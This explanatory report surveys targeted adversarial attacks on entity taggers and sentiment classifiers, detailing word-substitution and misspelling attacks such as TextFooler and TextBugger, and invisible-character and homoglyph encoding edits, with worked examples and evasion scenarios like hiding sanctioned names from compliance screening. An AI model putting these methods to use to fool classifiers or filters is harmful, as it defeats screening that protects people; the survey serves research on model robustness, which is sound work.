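# Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Named Entity Recognition and Sentiment Analysis Models

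## Entity taggers, sentiment classifiers and adversarial inputs

Named entity recognition (NER) marks the words in a text that name a person, place, organisation or other listed type of thing. Sentiment analysis labels a text by the attitude or emotion it expresses. Programs do both on large volumes of text. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) lists search, redaction and compliance screening among the uses of NER, and companies use sentiment labels to follow public opinion and support customer service. An adversarial attack on such a program is a small edit to a text that changes the program's answer but not a human reader's. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks the new answer in advance, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

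*Bad Characters*, by Nicholas Boucher, Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and Nicolas Papernot, is a central study of targeted attacks on both named entity recognition and sentiment analysis. The attacks change a text's stored characters without changing its appearance. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), describes the same experiments at greater length.

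### From characters to a label

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns each character a number called its code point. In hexadecimal, R is 0052, e is 0065, a is 0061 and l is 006C. Boucher counts 143,859 characters in the standard, from 154 scripts. To display text, software looks up each code point and draws the shape that the font supplies. A language model works from the code points, not the shapes, so two characters that look alike to a reader can be different inputs to the model.

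A tokenizer first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so the model can process words that never occurred in its training data. The sentence "Real Madrid played beautifully" might become five tokens: Real, Madrid, played, beautiful, ly. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers), and its layers then recompute every vector using the others. By the last layer, the vector for "Madrid" also depends on "Real" and "played", so an edit to one word can change the output at another.

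A sentiment classifier gives the whole text one label. In the common design that Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, uses, a final layer takes a single vector that stands for the text and returns one number per label. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax formula turns logits z₁ to zₖ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose the logits for the example are 2.0 for positive and −1.0 for negative. The probability of positive is then about 0.95, and the classifier returns "positive". The label depends only on which logit is larger, so an edit that shrinks the gap from 3 to 0.1 doesn't change the label, but one more small edit may flip it.

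An entity tagger applies its final layer to every token's vector, so it produces a separate set of logits, and a separate tag, for each token. B marks the beginning of a name, I marks a token inside a name, and O marks a token outside any name. B and I also carry the type of the name:

| Token | Real | Madrid | played | beautiful | ly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | B-ORG | I-ORG | O | O | O |

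Tjong Kim Sang's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task* uses the club Real Madrid as an example of an organisation. If the tagger labelled "Real" as O and "Madrid" as B-LOC, the output would name a city, though the sentence refers to the club.

The B tag separates adjacent names. In "Real Madrid Barcelona", three I-ORG tags in a row would not show where one club's name ends and the next begins, so a B on "Barcelona" marks the boundary. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder) uses B only in this situation, so both words of "Real Madrid" would get I-ORG in the original format. Many later systems put a B at the start of every name, as in the table.

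### The data

CoNLL-2003 (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder) is the standard test for entity taggers. Its English half consists of Reuters news stories from August to December 1996. Annotators at the University of Antwerp labelled the names in the training, development and test sets by hand as person, location, organisation or miscellaneous. In the paper's example, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", "U.N." is an organisation, "Ekeus" a person and "Baghdad" a location. Miscellaneous covers everything else, from adjectives such as "Italian" to events such as the 1000 Lakes Rally, and is the smallest type, with 702 of the 5,648 names in the English test set. Each type has a B tag and an I tag, and O marks tokens outside any name, so there are nine possible tags per token.

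The usual score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the names a system returned that are correct, and recall R is the share of the names in the data that the system found. A name counts as correct only if its boundaries and type both match the data exactly. Returning "Madrid" where the data have "Real Madrid" therefore counts as two errors, one missed name and one incorrect name.

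Two recurring sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, come from film reviews and use the labels positive and negative. SST-2 consists of phrases and single sentences, while IMDB contains whole reviews. In tests by Valdes Gonzalez, prompts averaged 333 tokens for IMDB and 73 for SST-2, including instructions, so an attacker has far more places to edit in the longer reviews. The Emotion dataset has short Twitter messages and six labels: sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise.

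Boucher used the CoNLL-2003 and Emotion datasets for the targeted attacks. The victim models, whose output the attacker wants to change, were a version of BERT for named entity recognition (NER) and a version of DistilBERT for emotion classification. BERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors and does not write text, and DistilBERT is a smaller model based on it. Developers had fine-tuned each model by training it further on labelled examples of its task. The BERT tagger was the default NER model at the time on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

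### Prompting in place of fine-tuning

By 2026 an operator could also prompt a general language model to do either task. On sentiment, these models perform about as well as encoders. Valdes Gonzalez measured macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. On SST-2, BERT and a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 both reached 94.4%. On IMDB, the prompted model scored 96.5% and the best encoder 94.8%. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) compared newer systems on four emotions in ten social-media datasets. The three best systems without task-specific training, including GPT-6 Luna, averaged about one point below an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset, though the test sets were too small to rule out a gap of four or five. The same systems beat encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset by 8 to 15 points. *NEPSEE* (2026) reports that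 three commercial models scored slightly higher than the best encoder on three-label Nepali sentiment, at 0.882 to 0.896 against 0.877.

Instructions alone work less well for names. On German texts, *NER-D* (2026) reports average exact-match F1 of only 0.430 to 0.507 for models that received no examples. Adding examples helps a good deal. In *IntLawNER*, Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.793 to 0.873 on international law by adding five worked examples to the prompt, compared with 0.849 for a fine-tuned encoder. Large models can also be fine-tuned. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters to copy out the sentence with brackets around the names instead of tagging tokens. It scored 93.85 on CoNLL-2003, against 91.70 for a BERT tagger. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical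 Named Entity Recognition* (2026), all eight fine-tuned language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT baselines when given enough room for their output.

The small models remain in use because they cost less. Valdes Gonzalez estimated that labelling a million IMDB reviews costs about $12 with DistilBERT and $843 with GPT-4o. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, found that prompted models often matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, but still judged the encoders more practical for large-scale annotation.

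### What makes an input adversarial

An edited text is an adversarial input if the edit changes the model's answer but not the correct answer. If "beautifully" in the example is changed to "gorgeously" and a classifier now returns "negative", the classifier has made an error. Changing the word to "badly" instead causes a label shift, meaning that the correct answer changes, so "negative" is now right. The same distinction applies to names. "Real Sociedad" is also a football club, so replacing "Madrid" with "Sociedad" should leave the tags unchanged. "Real people played beautifully" contains no name, so a tagger that returns only O for it is working properly.

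*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) sets a somewhat different requirement, that people should not easily notice the edit. An edit often meets both requirements, but it can meet only one. Most readers would notice the misspelling "beautifuly" and still call the sentence positive. Deleting a "not" reverses the meaning, but a reader who has never seen the original cannot notice the deletion. The paper also notes that asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually rely on automatic proxies for human judgement.

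Ordinary typing errors can meet both conditions by accident, whereas an attacker tries many edits and keeps one that works. Suppose a sentence has a hundred possible misspellings and one of them flips its label. A random misspelling will cause an error about 1% of the time, but an attacker who can test all hundred will always succeed. A low error rate on noisy text is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against attack.

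Adversarial inputs differ from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. An adversarial input is given to the model after training and does not change it.

An attacker may want to hide a name from a compliance system that uses a tagger to find names in payment messages and then compares them with a list of sanctioned people. If the tagger labels a listed person's name as O, the system never checks it against the list. A company may also judge a product by counting favourable and unfavourable posts, and a rival could skew the count with posts that readers see as normal praise but the classifier labels as complaints. On social media, people who want to spread abusive content alter it to get past automatic filters, as Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing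 Applications*.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks in symbols

Let x be the original text, f the model and p the function that makes the edit. Boucher defines the two goals as follows:

- untargeted attack: f(p(x)) ≠ f(x)
- targeted attack: f(p(x)) = t, where t is an output fixed in advance

Both have the limit dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b, where dist measures how much the edited text differs from the original, such as the number of replaced words or inserted characters. The perturbation budget b is the most the attacker may change. Boucher ran the experiments with budgets from zero to five edits.

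These formulas don't include the correct answer, so they express only the first condition for an adversarial input. The second has to come from restrictions on p, such as allowing it only to swap in synonyms, or only to make changes that don't show on the screen. Experiments must check whether a given restriction keeps the correct answer fixed. The untargeted formula compares the new output with the model's earlier output, so an edit that corrects a wrong answer also satisfies it. The targeted formula allows t to be the answer the model already gave, which matters when researchers count successes.

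The difference in difficulty between targeted and untargeted attacks depends on the number of possible outputs. SST-2 and IMDB have only two labels, so the two attacks are equivalent as long as t is not the original label. On Emotion, an untargeted attack has five acceptable outcomes and a targeted attack has one. The gap can be much larger for a tagger. Five tokens with nine possible tags each allow 59,049 outputs, and an untargeted attack succeeds with any of them except the original. A targeted attacker might need one exact sequence of tags or just a single tag on a single name, which is far easier to achieve.

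### What the attacker can observe

An attacker with the model's weights has white-box access. Alsmadi and colleagues' definition also includes the architecture and the loss function (the measure of error used in training). The attacker can use these to compute gradients, which indicate how strongly each part of the input affects the loss and so which tokens are worth changing. In an image, the attacker can nudge each pixel a little in the harmful direction, but text has no such small steps, so the attacker must find real characters or words to put in.

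An attacker without the model's weights has black-box access and must rely on what the system returns. If it returns scores, the attacker can see that an edit lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.80, keep that edit and build on it. If it returns only the label, the attacker sees no progress until the label flips. Boucher compared the two cases on a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With five edits, targeted attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time when the attacker had the probabilities and 79.6% when the attacker had only the label. Hiding the scores therefore gave almost no protection at five edits, but this was one model with three labels, and scores may well help an attacker more when there are more labels.

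An attacker who cannot query the victim model has to prepare the edit on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim.

Real systems differ in how much they reveal. Anyone can download the weights of a public tagger such as the one on Hugging Face. Commercial language models, as Valdes Gonzalez notes, typically return only an answer, or likelihood figures that are hard to compare between providers. The decision models that several companies released in September and October 2026 choose from a fixed list of options and, as Piccolo and colleagues describe, return a probability for each. A score-based attack needs this feedback. Boucher allowed the attacker unlimited queries, but a service that charges for each request or caps their number would make the same search harder.

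## Replacing or misspelling words to change a sentiment label

A 200-word review with ten possible synonyms for each word has 11²⁰⁰ versions, far too many to test against a classifier. Most attacks therefore first rank the words by how much they affect the prediction, usually by removing each word in turn and measuring how the classifier's score changes. They then replace or misspell the words one at a time, starting with the most important, until the label changes.

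### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which later studies often use for comparison. TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it needs the classifier's scores as well as its label.

TextFooler begins by scoring the importance of every word. Let F_Y(X) be the classifier's score for label Y on text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If deleting w leaves the label at Y, the importance of w is the drop in Y's score:

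I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to Z, TextFooler also adds the rise in Z's score:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

When there are only two labels and their scores sum to 1, the two bracketed terms are equal, so a word whose deletion flips the label gets twice the importance score it would otherwise get. TextFooler sorts the words by importance and skips stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

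TextFooler then collects up to 50 candidate replacements for the most important word from a table of word vectors. Words that people use in similar ways have vectors that point in similar directions. TextFooler measures this similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and accepts only candidates above 0.7. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) had adjusted these vectors to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.

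Two filters shorten the list of candidates. The first removes any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word. The second puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn the original and new sentences into vectors, and removes the candidate if the vectors are not close enough.

If any surviving candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the original label's score, if any lowers it, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words to try.

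### A worked example with invented scores

The sentence, candidates and scores here are all made up. A classifier gives "A charming story with superb acting and a slow ending" a positive score of 0.92. Deleting each word that is not a stop word gives these results:

| Deleted word | Positive score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.45 | 0.47 + 0.47 = 0.94 |
| charming | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| acting | 0.88 | 0.04 |
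| story | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| ending | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.05 |

Deleting "superb" changes the label to negative, so that word gets the double score. "Slow" counts against the film, so deleting it makes the classifier more confident that the review is positive.

TextFooler starts with "superb". Suppose the word vectors offer five candidates and the threshold for sentence similarity is 0.80:

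| Candidate | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | adjective | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| outstanding | adjective | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| wondrous | adjective | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| lavish | adjective | 0.74 | not tested |
| superbly | adverb | not tested | not tested |

"Superbly" fails the part-of-speech filter and "lavish" fails the similarity filter. None of the other three candidates flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "wondrous", which has the lowest positive score, and moves on to replacing "charming". The candidates for that word are "delightful" (similarity 0.87, positive score 0.69), "cute" (0.86 and 0.47) and "quaint" (0.83 and 0.38). Both "cute" and "quaint" flip the label. TextFooler picks "cute" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, even though "quaint" lowers the positive score further.

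The result is "A cute story with wondrous acting and a slow ending", which the classifier labels negative with a score of 0.53. The attack changed two of the ten words and used 17 queries: one for the original, ten for the deletions and six for the candidates. Real attacks test more candidates. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries against BERT for sentences of about 20 words.

### How well TextFooler worked

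The usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack has tried to change each one. Jin and colleagues tested a fine-tuned BERT on MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and on the full reviews of IMDB. On MR, where sentences average 20 words, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with 16.7% of the words changed, or about three per sentence. On IMDB, where reviews average 215 words, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% changed, or about thirteen per review. The accuracy of an older design, a convolutional network that reads word vectors, fell from 89.2% to zero on IMDB.

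TextFooler's ranking of words accounts for most of the effect. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words on MR but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The sentence-similarity filter slightly weakens the attack (accuracy would have fallen to 6.2% without it) but prevents some poor substitutions. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the filter and with "diction" when it did not.

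### Candidates from a masked language model

A table of word vectors has one entry per word, whatever the word means in a given sentence. "Pop" can mean father, and *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) includes an IMDB review in which an attack turned "pop in this movie" into "dad in this movie". The sentence filter is supposed to catch such errors, but it only checks candidates that were already selected using the vectors.

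Two attacks from 2020 instead get their candidates from BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words and so can suggest words that fit a particular context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks the target word and takes BERT's 50 most likely fillers. For "poor" in the paper's example, "The restaurant service was poor", word vectors might suggest "broke", while a model that sees the whole sentence might suggest "terrible". A filler can still be fluent but have the wrong meaning. For example, BERT may suggest "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore keeps filters for part of speech and sentence similarity.

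*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) masks words only to rank them, by measuring how far the correct label's logit falls when each word is masked. It leaves words unmasked when it looks for replacements. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, but BERT's suggestions stay closer to the original when "cat" is left in the input. Leaving the text unmasked also lets BERT produce suggestions for every position in a single pass. For sentiment, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms from the suggestions, because BERT doesn't reliably separate them from synonyms.

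On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 90.9% to 11.4%, slightly below the 13.6% under TextFooler. It changed 4.4% of the words and used 454 queries per review, compared with 6.1% and 1,134 for TextFooler. In one example, the classifier switched its label for a favourable review to negative when "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it".

BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, can also insert words. It changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT labelled the result negative although two of the three added words are favourable. On MR, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 44.1% when BAE only replaced words, and to 19.2% when it replaced a word and then inserted another beside it. TextFooler lowered it to 30.7%. Replacement alone was weaker than TextFooler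 against BERT on all four sentiment datasets, which Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect is because the attacking model and the victim started from the same weights.

### Changing the order of the search

TextFooler ranks words before it looks for replacements. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), a 2019 attack, also considers the replacements when it ranks words. A word's saliency is the drop in the correct label's probability when the attack removes the word. PWWS weights this by the drop that the word's best synonym causes, so an important word without a damaging synonym ranks lower. The synonyms come from a dictionary, which excludes most unrelated words but still doesn't account for the surrounding sentence.

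The genetic attack of Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, has no ranking stage. It keeps a population of 60 edited versions of the text and improves them over up to 20 generations:

1. To make an edit, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It takes up to eight neighbours from the adjusted word vectors, keeps the four that a language model finds most likely in context, and uses the one that most raises the score of the label it wants.
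2. The attack scores every version in the population by the classifier's probability for the wanted label, and stops if one of them already has that label.
3. Otherwise it carries the best version over unchanged and draws pairs of parents, with higher-scoring versions more likely to be chosen. A child takes each word from one parent or the other at random, and then receives one more edit.

This attack was tested on an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word) with 90% accuracy on IMDB. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews that the network had labelled correctly, changing 14.7% of the words. Making the same edits greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. Combining versions therefore helped, presumably because some replacements only work together. In one review, the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot",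 along with a few other words, and the label went from negative to positive.

The genetic attack needs many queries. When Li, Ma and colleagues ran it on BERT, it used 6,493 queries per IMDB review and still left accuracy at 45.7%, though they tested it on only 50 reviews. Beam search is a compromise that takes less computation. It keeps a few of the most promising edited texts at each step instead of just one. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) use it in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* because replacing words strictly in order of importance can change more of them than necessary.

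### Choosing edits with gradients

An attacker with white-box access can replace many queries with a calculation. HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, treats each character position as a vector with a 1 for the character that is there and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. Changing a to b moves the 1 from one slot to another. If J is the loss, the gradient gives an estimate of how much the change would increase it:

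estimated increase in J = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible change in the text. An attacker without gradients would have to query the model separately for each change. HotFlip then uses beam search to find edits that work well together.

The same method can replace whole words, but under strict limits it rarely changed a sentiment classifier's label. Ebrahimi and colleagues required a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and allowed only one or two replacements per sentence. They found 41 successful edits, covering 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. TextFooler's figures are much higher, but it used a looser similarity threshold, set no fixed limit on the number of words replaced, and attacked different models. More recently, *Breaking BERT* (2025) used a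 gradient attack on a BERT classifier of Twitter messages, aiming to cause a targeted error.

### Visible misspellings

DeepWordBug keeps the ranking stage but misspells the important words instead of replacing them. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, 2018) designed it mainly for classifiers with a fixed dictionary, which give every word outside the dictionary the same "unknown" vector. A reader still recognises "Computer" when it is misspelled as "Comptuer", "Computnr", "Compter" or "Comnputer", but the classifier gets only the "unknown" vector.

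Gao and colleagues tried several ways of ranking words. One replaces the word with the unknown marker and records the change in the score. Another compares the score of the text up to and including the word with the score of the text that stops just before it. A third compares the score of the text from the word to the end with the score of the text that starts just after it. Combining the last two and editing up to 30 characters lowered an LSTM's accuracy on positive and negative Amazon reviews from 95.5% to 36.2%, while misspelling randomly chosen words left it at 93.9%. The reviews averaged 83 words and each edit affected one word, so up to about 36% of the words in a review of average length could change.

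Ranking by gradient left it at 86.9%, even though that method requires white-box access. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but turning a word into an unknown one is a large change, so measuring the effect directly can be more informative.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines misspellings with word replacements. For each important word, it tries five edits and keeps the most damaging. "Foolish" could become "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". It ranks words by gradient when it has white-box access. With black-box access, it first scores each sentence of a review separately, ignores those whose label differs from the whole review's, and then ranks the remaining words by the effect of deleting each one. This saves queries on long texts.

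With white-box access, TextBugger succeeded on 86.7% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM that was 90.7% accurate before the attack, and changed 6.9% of the words. Li, Ji and colleagues also attacked the 2018 versions of commercial services. On IMDB, they report a 100% success rate against Amazon's service with 1.2% of the words changed, 100% against Microsoft's with 5.7%, and 70.1% against Google's with 1.9%. The companies replied that they would fix the problem in their next versions, so these figures do not describe the current services.

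Newer encoders such as BERT split an unfamiliar spelling into known pieces, so a misspelled word may keep some of its meaning. Misspelling words seems to work less well against these encoders than replacing them, at least on other tasks. In Fazla and colleagues' tests on five kinds of misinformation, misspelling words with DeepWordBug changed BERT's answer in 23% to 53% of cases, while replacing words with BERT-Attack changed it in 44% to 96%.

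### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) return to genetic search in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. Their attack, GAversary, stores each version of the text as a list of positions and replacements and combines these lists at random. It differs from the 2018 attack mainly in how it finds candidate words. GAversary hides the target word, uses up to four words on either side to estimate a vector that fits the gap, and takes the words nearest to that estimate. It then picks the one that most helps to change the label. It can change any word except stop words, and it doesn't filter replacements by part of speech or sentence similarity.

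On MR, GAversary reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network from 76.8% to 5.8% and that of BERT from 84.2% to 19.5%, changing about 21% of the words in each case. Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE and with A2T, a 2021 attack that ranks words by gradient. The table lists these results alongside the older ones for BERT.

| Attack | Data | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Tested by |
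|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | Jin and colleagues |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | Jin and colleagues |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | Li, Ma and colleagues |
| A2T | MR | 84.2% | 59.8% | 12.0% | Singh and colleagues |
| BAE | MR | 84.2% | 36.5% | 13.7% | Singh and colleagues |
| GAversary | MR | 84.2% | 19.5% | 20.7% | Singh and colleagues |

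GAversary clearly beat the two attacks it was compared with, but it changed far more words. Singh and colleagues did not test TextFooler, which left a lower accuracy on MR in its published results and changed fewer words. However, results from different papers are only roughly comparable. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler on their own BERT classifier for IMDB, accuracy fell to 32.0%, more than twice the figure Jin and colleagues reported.

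The examples also suggest that fitting words to their context remains difficult. GAversary changed "some of the figures from the real-life story" to "some of the numerals", the same kind of error as "dad in this movie". It also turned "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" into "a emphatic, naturally whopping piece".

Other recent attacks use a language model to rewrite more of the text. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, attacked classifiers that label Bangla texts as positive, negative or neutral. One of their attacks paraphrases the text with a model trained for that task, and another translates it into English and back. A third ranks words by the effect of deleting them and uses a multilingual masked model to fill the gaps. They tested these alongside TextFooler and BAE on five encoders, and the two older attacks were more successful, with BAE reaching a success rate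 of 54.2%. This is not very surprising, because in the pseudocode the two rewriting attacks produce one new version of each text and check whether the label has changed, without using the classifier's scores to guide a second attempt. Both also aim to preserve the text's meaning, which rules out many edits that would change the label.

The word-filling attack can change a low-confidence prediction with a small edit. In one example, the classifier was only 53% confident that a sentence was positive, and a single new word changed the label to neutral with 52% confidence.

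The models attacked in these newer studies are still fine-tuned encoders and older networks. Singh and colleagues mention large language models only as a possible future source of candidates. The studies' results are relevant to the many systems that still use small encoders, but they are weak evidence of how often the same edits would change a prompted 2026 model's answer.

### Why sentiment labels are exposed

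In most reviews, much of the text describes what happens in a film or what was on the menu, and a few phrases give the verdict. TextBugger's sentence ranking relies on this. Li, Ma and colleagues found reviews easier to attack than other texts, and concluded that a classifier reading a long review tends to depend on only a few words. Their evidence is that BERT-Attack had to change only 4.4% of the words in IMDB reviews, compared with 15.4% in short news items. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the reviews are about five times as long, so the attack changed about nine words per review and about seven per news item.

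Other comparisons between sentiment and news topics give mixed results. GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5% on film-review sentences but only from 95.1% to 73.2% on news topics, while TextFooler cut it to about 12% on both. One plausible reason for a difference is that news stories contain more clues to their label. A football report may contain "match", "goal" and "league", any of which identifies the topic, while a one-sentence review may have only one word of praise. Reviews also often mix praise and criticism, so a small change to either can change the label. One of HotFlip's successful edits changed "good" to "terrific" in a sentence that praises a film's name and condemns the film, which was enough to make the model label it positive.

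A further problem for sentiment is that word vectors often place opposites close together. Software learns a word's vector from the words that appear near it, and "expensive" and "inexpensive" appear in almost the same sentences. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, Mrkšić and colleagues found that the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included both "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Li, Ji and colleagues noticed the same problem with "worst" and "better" in another set of vectors. For TextBugger, they switched to GloVe and used each word's five nearest neighbours as synonyms, but on Mrkšić and colleagues' evidence, this does not solve the problem.

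Mrkšić and colleagues' remedy is to move the vectors after training. Let d be the distance between two words, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity. Their method minimises the sum of three penalties:

- for each known pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the pair apart until their vectors are at right angles
- for each known pair of synonyms, d, which pulls the pair together
- for each pair of words that were neighbours originally, max(0, d_new − d_old), which stops them from drifting apart

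After this adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The lists contained 12,802 pairs of antonyms for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words, so many opposites were missing. Some of the missing pairs moved apart anyway because their neighbours had moved. However, the method does not correct every pair, and "dinner" and "breakfast" remained too close.

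Masked language models have the same weakness, since "good" and "bad" fit the same gap. Fazla and colleagues used a masked model without an antonym filter, and human judges found that only 7% of a sample of the successful edits, all from fact-checking data, kept the original meaning. In sentiment analysis, swapping in an antonym often changes the correct label, but an automatic test that still uses the old label will count the model's correct new prediction as a successful attack. Topic classification is much less affected, because a story about cheap oil is still a business story if "cheap" becomes "expensive".

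## Changing the encoding while the text looks the same

An encoding perturbation changes the stored characters of a text while the displayed text stays the same, or nearly the same. This avoids the visible changes made by replacing or misspelling words, and the risk that a badly chosen synonym will change what a sentence means. The attack works because a model processes code points, not the glyphs (the shapes in a font) that appear on the screen. Some control characters also have no glyph of their own but can make display software hide stored letters or show them in a different order.

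Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, count an edit as imperceptible if the text looks the same in software that follows the standard, or if the change is too subtle for the average reader to notice in common fonts. They describe four classes of edit: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. The paper's own title contains 1,000 invisible characters after the word "Bad".

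### Earlier uses in fraud and spam

Scammers used such tricks long before researchers tried them on language models. The earliest case that Boucher and colleagues found dates from July 2000, when a fake site at paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, collected PayPal passwords. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher wrote about lookalike web addresses in 2002, and *Stumbling Blocks* (2024) credits them with introducing homoglyphs to computer security. Most browsers now convert suspicious addresses into Punycode, which uses only basic Latin characters, so paypal.com with two Cyrillic a's appears as xn--pypl-53dc.com. Punycode does not protect text outside web addresses.

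By 2011, scammers were also disguising malware with control characters that reverse the order in which text is displayed. A file name made up of "report", a reversing character and "fdp.exe" appears as "reportexe.pdf", but the computer treats the file as a program. In 2018, developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed zero-width characters that had appeared in extortion emails. Late that year, the security company Avanan found phishing emails that used zero-width characters inside malicious links to get past Microsoft's checks in Office 365, according to *Fall of Giants* (2021).

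Researchers then used similar methods against language models. VIPER, the attack in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), replaces characters with similar-looking ones. It substantially lowered models' performance on several tasks but affected human readers only mildly or not at all. *Fall of Giants* used zero-width characters against commercial text services and lists 24 that an attacker could insert. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues call their attacks the first imperceptible ones against modern language models, but *Fall of Giants* came out two months earlier, in April 2021, so it has the better claim to being first with zero-width characters.

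### Invisible characters

Some Unicode characters are invisible and take up no space. They include the zero-width space (code point U+200B), the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and the zero-width joiner (U+200D). If an attacker puts a zero-width space between the d and the r of "Madrid", the sentence "Real Madrid played beautifully" looks normal but has 31 characters instead of 30.

A tokenizer that keeps the extra character may replace it with an "unknown" token or split the word in two. Boucher and colleagues give an example of splitting from an English-to-French translation model. They put one zero-width joiner after the first letter of "about" in "And I think about my father", and the translation contained "un bout de course". The model had apparently received "bout", which is also a French word, as a separate word. In another version, an invisible character split "father" into "fat" and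 "her", and the translation mentioned "ma masse adipeuse", or "my fatty mass".

Search engines had the same weakness. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners returned none until the researchers reported the problem.

The Unicode standard defines these characters as invisible, so the font usually makes no difference. A font designer could choose to draw them, but common fonts do not. When a font simply lacks a character, most software shows a box or a question mark in its place, so letters from Linear B, an ancient Greek script that many fonts lack, would be a poor choice for an attacker.

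### Homoglyphs

The Latin letter a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) look identical in most fonts. An attacker who replaces the Latin a in "Madrid" with the Cyrillic one changes one stored character without changing the text's length.

If the vocabulary contains a token with the Cyrillic letter, the model uses that token's vector, which it probably learned from fewer examples and from text in another language. Otherwise the tokenizer substitutes the unknown token. When Boucher and colleagues typed "paypal" into Google Translate with a Cyrillic а, the Russian output was "папа", which means "father".

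Homoglyphs depend on the font more than the other classes do, because a designer doesn't have to draw two letters alike. Unicode publishes one list of characters that should look the same and another of characters that people are likely to confuse. Boucher and colleagues took their homoglyphs from the first list, which is stricter. They got similar results when they used an image-recognition network to group one font's glyphs by appearance, so an attacker could build a list for an unusual font.

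### Reorderings

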